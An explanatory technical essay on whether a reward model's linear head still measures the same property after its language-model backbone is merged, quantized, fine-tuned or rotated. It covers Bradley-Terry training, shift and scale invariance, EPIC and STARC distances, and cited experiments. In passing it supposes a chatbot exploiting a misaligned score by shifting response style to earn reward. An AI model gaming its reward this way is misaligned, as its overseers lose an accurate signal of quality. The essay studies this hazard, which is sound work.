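# Whether a reward head keeps its meaning when the model beneath it changes

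## How a reward head turns a model's internal state into a score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. A higher score should mean that people would prefer the response. Developers use these scores to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and to pick the best of several drafts. Almost all of a typical reward model is an ordinary language model, called the backbone. The reward head is a single linear layer on top that converts the backbone's final internal vector into the score. The two parts are easy to separate, and people sometimes keep the head while changing the backbone.

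Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *DogeRM* with a reward model built on LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta. They trained the reward model on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference comparisons. They then averaged its weights with those of MetaMath-7B, a LLaMA-2 model that other researchers had tuned on mathematics, and put the old head on the result without retraining it. When the merged model chose among sixteen attempts at each of a set of grade-school maths problems, it chose correctly 40.7 per cent of the time, compared with 35.3 per cent for the original reward model.

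So the score has some use. But nobody had fitted the head to the averaged network's vectors, and the maths model had no preference training. The score may still reflect the preferences in UltraFeedback, aided by better arithmetic, or it may have become a rough detector of correct-looking maths. Accuracy on maths problems would rise in either case, so it can't distinguish between them.

### From text to a number

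To score a response, a reward model reads the prompt and response as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), usually ending with a special end-of-sequence token. The backbone passes the sequence through a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector at every token. The Llama-based example in Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the insides of reward models, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 coordinates. Information in such a network flows only from left to right, so only the vector at the last token can depend on the whole text, and the head computes the score from that vector. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as discarding the outputs at all other tokens, both in training and in use. The head would still return a number at any of those tokens, but it was not trained to produce meaningful scores there.

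Before the vector reaches the head, a normalisation layer divides it by its own overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The result is the hidden state $h$. The head then computes

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

where $w$ holds one weight per coordinate, the dot means "multiply coordinate by coordinate and add up", and $b$ is a constant. Take a toy head with three weights, $w = (1, -0.5, 0.25)$, and $b = 0$. A response with hidden state $(2, 1, 2)$ scores $2 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0$. One with hidden state $(1, 2, 2)$ scores $1 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$. In geometric terms $w$ is a direction, and the score records how far the hidden state lies along it. Nadaf treats this direction as the natural axis for every question about what a reward model computes.

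The head is tiny. In Nadaf's Llama example, it has 4,096 weights, while the backbone has roughly 8 billion. Some implementations omit the constant $b$, including the GPT-2 scoring class in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. Omitting it doesn't affect a comparison between two scores, because $b$ would add the same amount to both.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The weights come from comparisons. Each training example is a prompt $x$ with two responses, one that the annotator chose ($y_c$) and one that the annotator rejected ($y_r$). A model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 converts the difference between two scores into a probability that the first item wins, using the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice:

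$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the annotator chose the toy response that scored 2.0 over the one that scored 0.5. The reward margin is 1.5, the probability $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the margin would be −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70.

Adding 100 to the scores of both responses leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the difference between them, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows in its full derivation. The zero of a reward scale is therefore arbitrary, unless the trainer adds a term that pulls the average score towards zero, an option described in Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* documentation for its widely used training library. The loss ties the size of the difference to the odds that one response is preferred,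 but reward models with other designs use other scales, so a score of 2.0 can't be interpreted without knowing which model produced it. Nadaf measured typical gaps between preferred and dispreferred responses of 4.5 to 9.4 units in the Llama example, and of 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, a model that combines nineteen separate ratings.

### Head and backbone learn together

Usually the head starts with random weights, and training then adjusts every weight in the head and the backbone together. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for culturally appropriate behaviour this way, on Qwen3 language models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

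The gradient of the loss shows what joint training does. Write $\Delta$ for the margin and $h_c$, $h_r$ for the two hidden states. Each training step pushes $w$ in the direction

$$(1 - \sigma(\Delta))\,(h_c - h_r)$$

and, through the backbone's weights, pushes $h_c$ along $+w$ and $h_r$ along $-w$, with the same factor in front. The head turns towards whatever currently separates good responses from bad ones, while the hidden states spread out along wherever the head currently points. The factor $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$ is 0.82 when the toy pair is in the wrong order and 0.18 when it is in the right one. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, the gradient vanishes as the model becomes confident. Where all this settles depends partly on the random $w$ it started from.

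Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, compared training only the head with training the whole reward model, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. With 400,000 preference pairs, accuracy on held-out pairs was 63.8 per cent with the backbone frozen and 72.1 per cent with everything trained. With a tenth of the data, the figures were 63.9 and 68.8 per cent. Ten times more data did not improve the frozen version, which suggests that its accuracy was limited by the hidden states rather than by the number of examples. The frozen version even had a nonlinear head, which can extract more from a hidden state than a linear one can. A good part of what the finished reward model measured was not available in a form a small head could use until the backbone and head were trained together.

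The weights $w$ therefore have meaning only relative to the vectors that their own backbone produces. A second backbone could carry the same information as the toy one but store the first two coordinates in the opposite order. It would then represent the better response as $(1, 2, 2)$ and the worse one as $(2, 1, 2)$. The old head would score them 0.5 and 2.0, ranking the worse response higher without raising an error. Swapping the head's first two weights would restore the correct scores.

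A linear probe uses the same formula as a reward head but is trained differently. A researcher records a finished model's hidden states on texts that do and do not have some property (true and false statements, say) and fits $w$ and $b$ to tell the two groups apart. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model, so the probe can only find a direction that already exists. Like a reward head's weights, the probe's weights depend on one model's coordinates, so the exchange of coordinates described above would ruin it too.

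The difference matters because much of the evidence about fixed readouts comes from probes. A direction that pretraining created may well persist in other descendants of the same pretrained model. The direction a reward head uses depends a good deal on reward training, and there is no particular reason to expect it in a maths model that never had such training. If this reasoning is right, probe results overstate how well reward heads keep their meaning. A second argument, also not based on measurement, points the other way: joint training drives good and bad responses far apart along $w$, and a wide separation can withstand more disturbance than a small one.

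### Why people keep an old head

The original reward model still works on the text it was built for, so nobody has to move its head. People might move it because a new backbone contains knowledge the old one lacks, and training a new reward model properly is expensive. Lin and colleagues point out that preference data requires human annotators, who must be experts if the field is specialised. But language models already tuned on the field's texts are often free to download.

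The same problem arises with new modalities. In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for answers about images without collecting any image preferences for training. They merged a text-only reward model into the language part of a Llama vision model and kept the text reward head.

New model releases are another reason to want reuse, since a reward model stays tied to the generation of language model it was built from. Work on image generators suggests when reuse across releases is reasonable. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on one version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 could guide the training of a larger version, because both work in the same compressed image space. The paper explicitly makes no claim of transfer to arbitrary generators with different spaces.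 The result concerns a whole reward model rather than a transplanted head, but it depends on the same condition as the toy example, that the coordinates keep their meaning.

### What can change beneath it

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, which changes the backbone's weights. A popular form that takes less compute uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learn two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, giving $W + BA$. Adapters are small files that users can attach or remove in seconds, so it is easy to run a head on a backbone it was not trained with. A saved adapter can also omit the head, so Hugging Face tells users who train a reward model with LoRA to list the head explicitly among the parts to train and save in full.

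Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, to save memory and time. Users want the model to behave the same afterwards, but the rounding introduces small errors in every layer, and these errors reach the hidden state.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models with a common ancestor, number by number, without further training. Lin and colleagues used the simplest kind, a weighted average with 35 per cent from the maths model. The reward head is not averaged because the maths model has, in its place, a layer that predicts the next word.

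Stitching connects the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another, or only to its head. A small trained map, called the stitching layer, converts the first network's vectors into a form the second can use. The networks need not descend from the same model, and their vectors can differ in length. The choice of training objective for the map matters a great deal.

### Best-of-n and AUC

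Researchers often judge a reward model by best-of-n selection. They sample $n$ responses to a prompt, score each one, keep the highest scorer and check how good it is. The maths result at the start of this section is a best-of-16 figure. A random pick gives the baseline, and the share of prompts with at least one correct response among the $n$ gives the ceiling. The result depends only on which response scores highest for each prompt, so much else about the scores goes untested.

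An intact reward model can still do worse than random selection. On CultureForest, a test of open-ended answers in culturally specific situations, Yuan and colleagues found that random picks from sixteen candidates averaged 56.93 points. Their own 4-billion-parameter reward model reached 60.23, while Skywork Reward V2, a general-purpose reward model of the same size and family, got 55.37. The Skywork model's head and backbone were intact, but it had been trained to score something else. A poor best-of-n result on a new task is therefore weak evidence that a transplant has failed, unless the original reward model did well on the same task.

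The usual measure for probes and other detectors is AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two false statements score 4 and 2 on a falsehood probe, and two true ones score 3 and 1, the false statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value well below 0.5 means the readout tends to rank the examples backwards. Pairwise accuracy, the measure used in the Gemma comparison above, differs by comparing only responses to the same prompt.

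AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 5 to all four scores leaves the AUC at 0.75, but an alarm set to go off above 2.5 would now flag every statement, true or false.

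## What it means for two scores to measure the same property

Two scores can be "the same" in several senses, and a transplanted head may meet one but not another. For example, its AUC can stay unchanged while an alarm based on its score stops working. The table lists four senses, from strict to loose. Here $r(x,y)$ is the original score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r'(x,y)$ is the new one.

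| Kind of sameness | Condition | What it is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Same numbers | $r' = r$ | Every use of the original score |
| Same up to scale and shift | $r' = a\,r + f(x)$, with $a > 0$ | Choosing among responses to one prompt; reinforcement learning, once the trainer allows for $a$ |
| Same rankings | $r'$ puts the responses to each prompt in the same order as $r$ | Best-of-n selection |
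| Same accuracy | $r'$ and $r$ agree with the labels on the same share of a benchmark's pairs | Reporting the same benchmark figure |

Each condition implies those below it. For example, two scores that rank responses the same way must have the same accuracy on any benchmark of paired responses, but two scores with the same accuracy may get different pairs right.

These conditions describe how closely two scores match on a set of texts, but the choice of texts also matters. Correct answers are often longer than wrong ones, so a score that responds to length can match a score that responds to correctness on most ordinary text. The two measure the same property only if they still match on texts where length and correctness don't go together, such as short correct answers and long wrong ones. Agreement on every possible text would guarantee this, but nobody can check them all.

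### A different shift for every prompt

Adding 100 to both scores in a pair leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, and the constant need not be the same for every prompt. Let $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$, where $f$ can be any function of the prompt. Then

$$r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) = r(x,y_c) + f(x) - r(x,y_r) - f(x) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

Adding a function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone to a reward doesn't change the margin between two responses to the same prompt, so training on preference pairs can't determine $f$. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) shows the same result for rankings of any number of responses, where $\exp(f(x))$ cancels from the numerator and denominator of every fraction. For this reason, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by some $f(x)$.

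Some training recipes do constrain the shift. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) adds a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every prompt's scores towards zero. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares each preferred response with every rejected response in the same batch, including responses to other prompts. The idealised form of that loss leaves only one constant free, shared by all prompts.

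### What reinforcement learning does with shift and scale

RLHF usually trains a chatbot, known as the policy, to earn a high average score without moving far from a reference model. The trainer subtracts a penalty from the score: a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. As Rafailov and colleagues recount, the policy that does best on this combined objective is

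$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Adding $f(x)$ to $r$ multiplies the numerator and every term of $Z(x)$ by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, so the factor cancels. Doubling $r$ changes the exponent to $2r/\beta$, which equals $r/(\beta/2)$, so it has the same effect as halving the penalty.

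If the reference model is equally likely to give either of the two toy responses, which scored 2.0 and 0.5, then with $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives the higher-scoring one with probability 0.82. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change that probability. Doubling both scores raises it to 0.95, and so does halving $\beta$ to 0.5. A trainer who knows that a transplant has doubled every margin can therefore restore the old behaviour by doubling $\beta$. But if the transplant has doubled the margins on coding prompts and halved them on medical ones, no single $\beta$ restores the old behaviour on both, even though every ranking is unchanged.

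Outside this setting, the shift can matter a great deal. A filter that keeps training examples scoring above 1.0 will admit almost anything on a topic where $f(x)$ has risen by 3. Keeping the top tenth of a whole dataset has the same weakness, because responses to prompts with a large upward shift will fill the selection even if they are poor.

When a developer combines several reward models, the effect of the shifts depends on the method. In a plain sum, the shifts add up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, so they cancel when the sum ranks responses to one prompt. They don't cancel if the developer takes the lowest or the median score across models, and *Helping or Herding?* introduced its penalty for this reason. Suppose model A gives two responses 2 and 1, and model B gives them 0 and 3. The lower scores are 0 and 1, so the second response wins. If B's scores were both 5 points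 higher, the lower scores would be 2 and 1, and the first response would win. The second response has the larger sum either way (4 against 2, then 9 against 7). But a sum is sensitive to the models' relative scale. If A's scores were multiplied by 4 and B's stayed at 0 and 3, the first response would win by 8 to 7. The shifts also affect whether a sum passes a fixed threshold.

### When rankings are enough

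Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank responses as the true reward would, so any strictly increasing transformation of that reward will serve. This is right for best-of-n selection, but less so for comparing policies by their average score. Suppose three responses score 0, 6 and 10. A policy that always gives the middle response averages 6, and one that picks the best or the worst with equal probability averages 5. Changing the middle score to 1 preserves the ranking of the responses but lowers the first policy's average to 1, so the second policy now has the higher average.

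*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule from decision theory that two ways of valuing a set of choices rank every possible gamble the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Applied to text, with each prompt allowed its own constant, this rule gives the condition "same up to scale and shift", which is therefore the natural one to use when the score will train a model.

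### Measuring the distance between two scores

Two scores will rarely meet the condition exactly, so a measure of how far they miss it is useful. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed one for reinforcement learning, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). In their setting an agent takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, lands in a state $s'$, and earns $R(s,a,s')$. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, never changes which policies are best, because over a long run the additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state. EPIC first removes any such addition by converting each reward to a standard, or canonical, form:

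$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen sample of transitions and defines the distance between them as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

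Scoring a response is a one-step version of this problem. The prompt is the state, the response is the action and nothing follows, so $\gamma = 0$ and the formula shrinks to

$$C(r)(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_Y\big[r(x,Y)\big],$$

the score minus the prompt's average score. Subtracting the average removes $f(x)$, and Pearson correlation ignores scale. A distance of zero then means that the two scores are the same up to scale and shift on the texts in the sample.

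Correlating scores without first subtracting each prompt's average can hide complete disagreement between two heads. Suppose one head scores two responses 11 and 10 on the first prompt, and 1 and 0 on the second. Another head gives 10 and 11, then 0 and 1. The two heads disagree about both pairs, yet the correlation over all four responses is 0.98, because both score the first prompt about 10 points higher. After subtracting each prompt's average, the correlation is −1. Gleave and colleagues found the same fault in a simpler method that correlates total returns. When the starting state varies, a shift can change the correlation to almost any value. The subtraction is unnecessary only in special cases. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) could use plain correlation because its reward depended only on the state the agent reached.

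EPIC needs adapting for text because it draws its random actions without regard to the state, which would mean averaging over responses written for other prompts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes a related weakness, that EPIC can be unreliable on physically impossible transitions. Averaging instead over responses sampled for the prompt being scored removes the shift just as well.

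### What the distances guarantee

EPIC comes with a bound on regret, the true reward lost by optimising the wrong reward function. If $D$ is the distance between $R_A$ and $R_B$, then a policy that is optimal for $R_B$ loses at most

$$16K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2\,(1-\gamma)^{-1} D$$

as measured by $R_A$. The constant $K$ reflects coverage: $K$ times the probability of a transition in the sample must be at least its probability under either optimal policy. In a small maze $K$ can be modest. For text it is likely to be enormous. If training leads a chatbot to give half the time a response that the sampling distribution would produce once in $10^{30}$ draws, $K$ is at least $5 \times 10^{29}$ and the bound says nothing useful.

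Poor coverage can make a distance misleading in mazes too. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function, Mirage, that matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than at the real goal. On the movements of a randomly acting agent, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than the 0.069 for a reward learned from preference comparisons. But agents trained on Mirage got an average true return of −30.4, against −5.6 for those trained on the learned reward. The distance to Mirage rose to 0.397 only when the sample mixed random and expert movements.

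Skalse and colleagues' STARC metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison) give a stronger guarantee. They standardise each reward, divide it by its size and measure how far apart the results lie. Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for a policy's expected return under the two rewards, and suppose the second reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$. A distance $d$ is *sound* if, for some constant $U$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1 - \min_\pi J_1\big)\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

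A distance is *sound* if a small value rules out a large loss, relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns. It is *complete* if some pair of policies has a loss of at least a fixed multiple $L$ of the distance times that gap, so that a large distance always means a large loss is possible. STARC metrics have both properties, and they equal zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has neither property by these definitions. Its bound uses the overall size of the reward, which can be very large even when all policies earn similar returns.

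In 49,152 comparisons of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC metric correlated with regret at 0.856 and EPIC at 0.778. The difference between the metrics narrows for one-shot scoring, since much of it concerns how rewards are spread over possible next states. One of Skalse and colleagues' standard forms subtracts each state's average return under a fixed policy. For text, that average is again the prompt's average score.

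The STARC proofs assume finitely many states and actions. Texts of limited length satisfy that assumption, but nobody can compute the distance over all of them, and the guarantee doesn't cover an estimate from a sample. Such estimates can also have large errors. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90, when the true value was 0, and the estimate for a reward and its negative was 1.71. The estimates ranked the two pairs correctly, but their magnitudes were badly off. For a reward head, the centred correlation is therefore a sensible summary of agreement on the texts at hand, but it gives no practical guarantee about what a chatbot will produce when it optimises the score.

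### Two heads with the same accuracy

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 pairs, annotators chose a correct, longer answer in 80 pairs, a correct but shorter answer in 10, and a wrong but longer answer in the other 10. A head that scores correctness perfectly and a head that scores length would each agree with the annotators on 90 pairs.

Comparing the two heads pair by pair would expose the difference, since they disagree on 20 pairs. But if the benchmark had contained only the 80 pairs in which the correct answer is also the longer one, both heads would score 100 per cent and rank every pair the same way. To separate them, someone would have to write pairs in which the correct answer is the shorter one, which the correctness head would get right and the length head would get wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,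 describe the same ambiguity in inferring goals from behaviour, where several reward functions usually fit one policy.

Li and colleagues produced a milder version with real heads. They froze Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, and trained two linear heads, each with 2,048 weights, on states from one of its middle layers, averaged over the response. Each head learned to score a real web caption above a copy with a planted error, such as a wrong colour. The first was trained on errors that CLIP, an older image-matching model, could detect, and the second on errors that CLIP could not. On Multimodal RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the heads scored 59.7 and 60.3 per cent. On a second benchmark, one head got 78.4 per cent of the hallucination pairs and 56.8 per cent of the reasoning pairs right, while the other got 72.0 and 63.4 per cent. Both heads read the same frozen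 backbone, so the difference came from the comparisons used to train them.

### When the texts change and the model does not

Another of their heads shows how a score can fail while still measuring the same property. Its training pairs ranked a human-written caption above a model-written one for the same image. On Multimodal RewardBench, where models wrote both responses, the head agreed with the labels only 36 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50 per cent. Li and colleagues also used it to choose the best of sixteen captions in four tests. In all four, its choices mentioned objects absent from the image more often than random picks did (in one test, 42.2 per cent of captions against 37.0).

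The proposed explanation is that the head learned to tell human-written responses from model-written ones, a distinction that matched the training labels perfectly. When both responses were model-written, the one that looked more human tended to be worse.

The relation between how human a text looked and its quality had changed, but the head and the hidden states it read had not. The same text would have received the same score before and after, so the head was presumably still measuring how human a text looked. In the toy example, by contrast, exchanging the coordinates changes the representation while the texts stay the same, so the old weights compute something new. Accuracy can drop in either case, so a drop alone doesn't show which has happened.

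Transplanting a reward head often changes both the backbone and the kind of text being scored. The merged maths reward model, for example, had a new backbone and was applied to maths problems, which are rather different from much of its preference data. Separating the effects of the two changes requires scoring the same texts, both familiar and new in kind, with the original and the transplanted head.

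### The same preferences on different base models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that two reward models trained on the same preference data don't measure the same property, so the property doesn't come from the data alone. The researchers began with ten highly ranked public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They asked 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score single words as answers. Psychologists had already sorted the words into agency (success, skill, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship).

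For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were of medium size, 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten top-scoring answers included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. Because these are rankings of answers to the same prompt, no shift or change of scale could explain these differences.

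Public models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues then trained their own from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), using identical preference data, loss and training settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, and then stopped closing. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the gap substantially. A third base model, Qwen2.5, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma, and its gap with Llama persisted at the largest amount of data they tried. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same leanings in the probabilities they gave to these words before any reward training.

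One-word answers are a narrow test, though earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer responses. The experiment also doesn't isolate the head, because Christian and colleagues trained with low-rank adapters, which alter the backbone, and didn't move a head from one model to another. The experiment does show that scores trained on identical data with an identical loss can measure different properties, and that the base model partly determines which property they measure.

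Li and colleagues come closer to isolating the representation because they kept their backbones frozen. Heads trained by one recipe on two sizes of Qwen3-VL responded to length in opposite ways, with a correlation between score and response length of −0.57 on the 2-billion-parameter model and +0.44 on the 8-billion one. On a benchmark category where length largely reveals the correct answer, accuracy was 96.7 per cent for the smaller model and 56.9 per cent for the larger. Each head was fitted afresh to its backbone, so even refitting on the same kind of data does not guarantee the same response to a feature.

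### Why the head alone cannot define the property

As the toy example with exchanged coordinates showed, two scores can measure the same property even when the heads' weights differ, and identical weights don't guarantee that they do. If a new backbone is known to keep the old coordinates, unchanged weights are good evidence that the property is the same, but that evidence depends on the backbone as well as the head.

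The whole computation from text to score determines which property is measured, so the original reward model is the obvious standard of comparison. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances such as EPIC when ground-truth rewards are available. They rarely are, but anyone who has kept the original model can use its scores instead. This is the right standard for a quantized backbone because quantization is meant to preserve the model's behavior.

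Matching the original's scores is only partly the right test of whether a reward head on a merged backbone still measures the same property. If the maths reward model had reproduced those scores exactly, the merge would have achieved nothing. The original presumably gave some wrong solutions high scores because it failed to detect the errors, and a backbone that is better at detecting errors should lower those scores. Measuring distance from the original would count that improvement as drift. The new score should still respond to correctness, helpfulness and tone in the same directions and in similar proportions, even as the backbone becomes better at recognising correctness. Accuracy on maths problems can't show whether it does, but a test could use pairs of answers that both have the arithmetic right, where only one follows the user's instructions. A preference score should still favour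 the answer that follows them, while a maths detector would score the two about the same.

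## What a fixed head sees when its input vectors move

A head with fixed weights can give a text a new score only if the text's hidden state has changed. Let $h$ be the hidden state that the original backbone produces for some text, and $h'$ the one that a changed backbone produces for the same text. The constant $b$ cancels, and the score changes by

$$\Delta r = w \cdot (h' - h).$$

Only movement along $w$ counts. In a model with 4,096 coordinates there are 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to $w$, and a hidden state can move any distance along them without altering the score. A movement of a given length changes the score most when it runs parallel to $w$, which gives the bound

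$$|\Delta r| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h' - h \rVert,$$

where the double bars stand for length. A movement in a random direction typically changes the score by only about a sixty-fourth of this limit, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. But training doesn't move hidden states at random. A small bound guarantees a small change, while a large bound says little.

Nadaf's measurements on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork for short) fit the formula well. Nadaf found directions for six concepts, such as agreement and hedging, added multiples of each to the model's internal vectors and recorded the score. The score rose linearly, by 1.00 per unit of the agreement direction and 0.71 per unit of hedging. The cosines of these directions with $w$ were 0.340 and 0.245. The slope divided by the cosine is between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts, as expected if the effective length of $w$ is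 about 2.9. In ArmoRM the same ratio varies by more than a factor of two, presumably because that model weights its nineteen ratings differently for each prompt and so has no single $w$.

For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the reward margin changes by

$$w \cdot \big[(h'_A - h_A) - (h'_B - h_B)\big].$$

If every response to a prompt moves by the same vector, the bracketed vector is zero and all the scores for that prompt shift by the same amount, $f(x)$. The order of A and B can reverse only if $\lVert w \rVert$ times the length of the bracketed vector is at least as large as the old margin.

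### Moving the backbone is like changing the head

Suppose the new hidden states are a fixed linear function of the old ones, $h' = Ah + c$, with a matrix $A$ and a constant vector $c$. Then

$$w \cdot (Ah + c) + b = (A^{\top} w) \cdot h + w \cdot c + b,$$

where $A^{\top}$ is $A$ with its rows and columns exchanged. Putting the old head on the new backbone therefore gives the same scores as keeping the old backbone and replacing $w$ with $A^{\top}w$, apart from a constant. Real changes are never exactly linear, and whatever $A$ and $c$ fail to capture adds its own term to the score. New knowledge will often sit in that remainder. If the old backbone couldn't detect an arithmetic error, no linear function of its hidden states can supply the missing information.

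The new weights are the sum of a multiple of the old ones and a perpendicular part, $A^{\top}w = \alpha w + u$. Together with the constant, this decomposition separates four effects. In the table, a hidden state has two coordinates, quality and style, and the head is $w = (1, 0)$, so the original score equals quality.

| Effect | Example of a new score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Shift ($w \cdot c$) | quality + 3 | Margins stay the same, but fixed thresholds fail |
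| Rescaling ($\alpha$ positive, $u = 0$) | 2 × quality | Rankings stay the same, but reinforcement learning needs a new $\beta$ |
| Loss of the old signal ($\alpha$ near 0) | 0 × quality | The score no longer separates good responses from bad |
| Leakage ($u \neq 0$) | quality − 0.5 × style | Rankings can change wherever style differs |

A change in $\alpha$ can rescale the old signal or effectively lose it, depending on what else the score contains. If it contains nothing else, 0.1 × quality still ranks responses perfectly. But once style or noise has leaked in, a factor of 0.1 may leave the old signal too weak to matter.

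Leakage can occur without a new feature. Suppose a head gives equal weight to correctness and tone, and the new backbone doubles the correctness coordinate. The head's effective weights on the old coordinates become $(2, 1)$, which is $1.5 \times (1, 1) + 0.5 \times (1, -1)$. The second term is leakage, because it makes the score depend on the difference between correctness and tone, which had no effect on the old score.

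### A rotation of 30 degrees

Now let the new backbone rotate every hidden state in the toy model by 30 degrees. The first coordinate becomes $\cos 30° \times$ quality $- \sin 30° \times$ style, so the old head's score is

$$0.87 \times \text{quality} - 0.5 \times \text{style}.$$

Response A has hidden state $(2, 1)$ and response B has $(1.5, -1)$. Before the rotation, A scores 2 and B scores 1.5. Afterwards, A scores 1.23 and B scores 1.80, so the worse response wins. If the style values were 0.1 and −0.1 instead, A would still win after the rotation, by 1.68 to 1.35. A loses its lead only if its style value exceeds B's by more than 1.73 times its advantage in quality. If B had the higher style value, the rotation would help A.

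So the harm depends on how much responses vary along the direction that leaks in, and the angle alone doesn't settle it. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the old hidden states among responses to one prompt, and write $\tilde{w}$ for $A^{\top}w$. The correlation between the old and new scores is

$$\rho = \frac{w^{\top} \Sigma \tilde{w}}{\sqrt{(w^{\top} \Sigma w)(\tilde{w}^{\top} \Sigma \tilde{w})}}.$$

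If quality and style are uncorrelated and have the same standard deviation, the correlation is 0.87, the cosine of 30 degrees. It falls to 0.40 if style's standard deviation is four times that of quality, and rises to 0.998 if it is a tenth. A benchmark whose responses have similar styles would therefore show almost no damage. But a chatbot trained on the new score would earn reward by lowering the style value of its responses, and would soon produce responses unlike those in the benchmark.

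The rotation removes no information, so a refit head with weights $(0.87, 0.5)$ would recover quality exactly. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure of how similar two sets of hidden states are, would be 1 here, its maximum, because rotation doesn't change it.

### Readouts that work by cancellation

A fixed readout can fail even when the backbone hardly changes how it stores the property of interest. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why with an example from brain recording. One channel carries a signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and another carries the heartbeat alone. The best readout has weights $(1, -1)$, which subtract the heartbeat and leave the signal. The second weight is as large in magnitude as the first, although its channel contains no signal. If a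 later change shrank the second channel by a fifth, the readout would return the signal plus a fifth of the heartbeat, which could swamp the signal if the heartbeat were strong.

Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish the weights from the activation pattern, the direction along which the data vary with the readout. For a single readout, the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma w$. In language models, the weights and the pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 linear probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The median cosine between them was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, both of which correspond to angles of more than 70 degrees.

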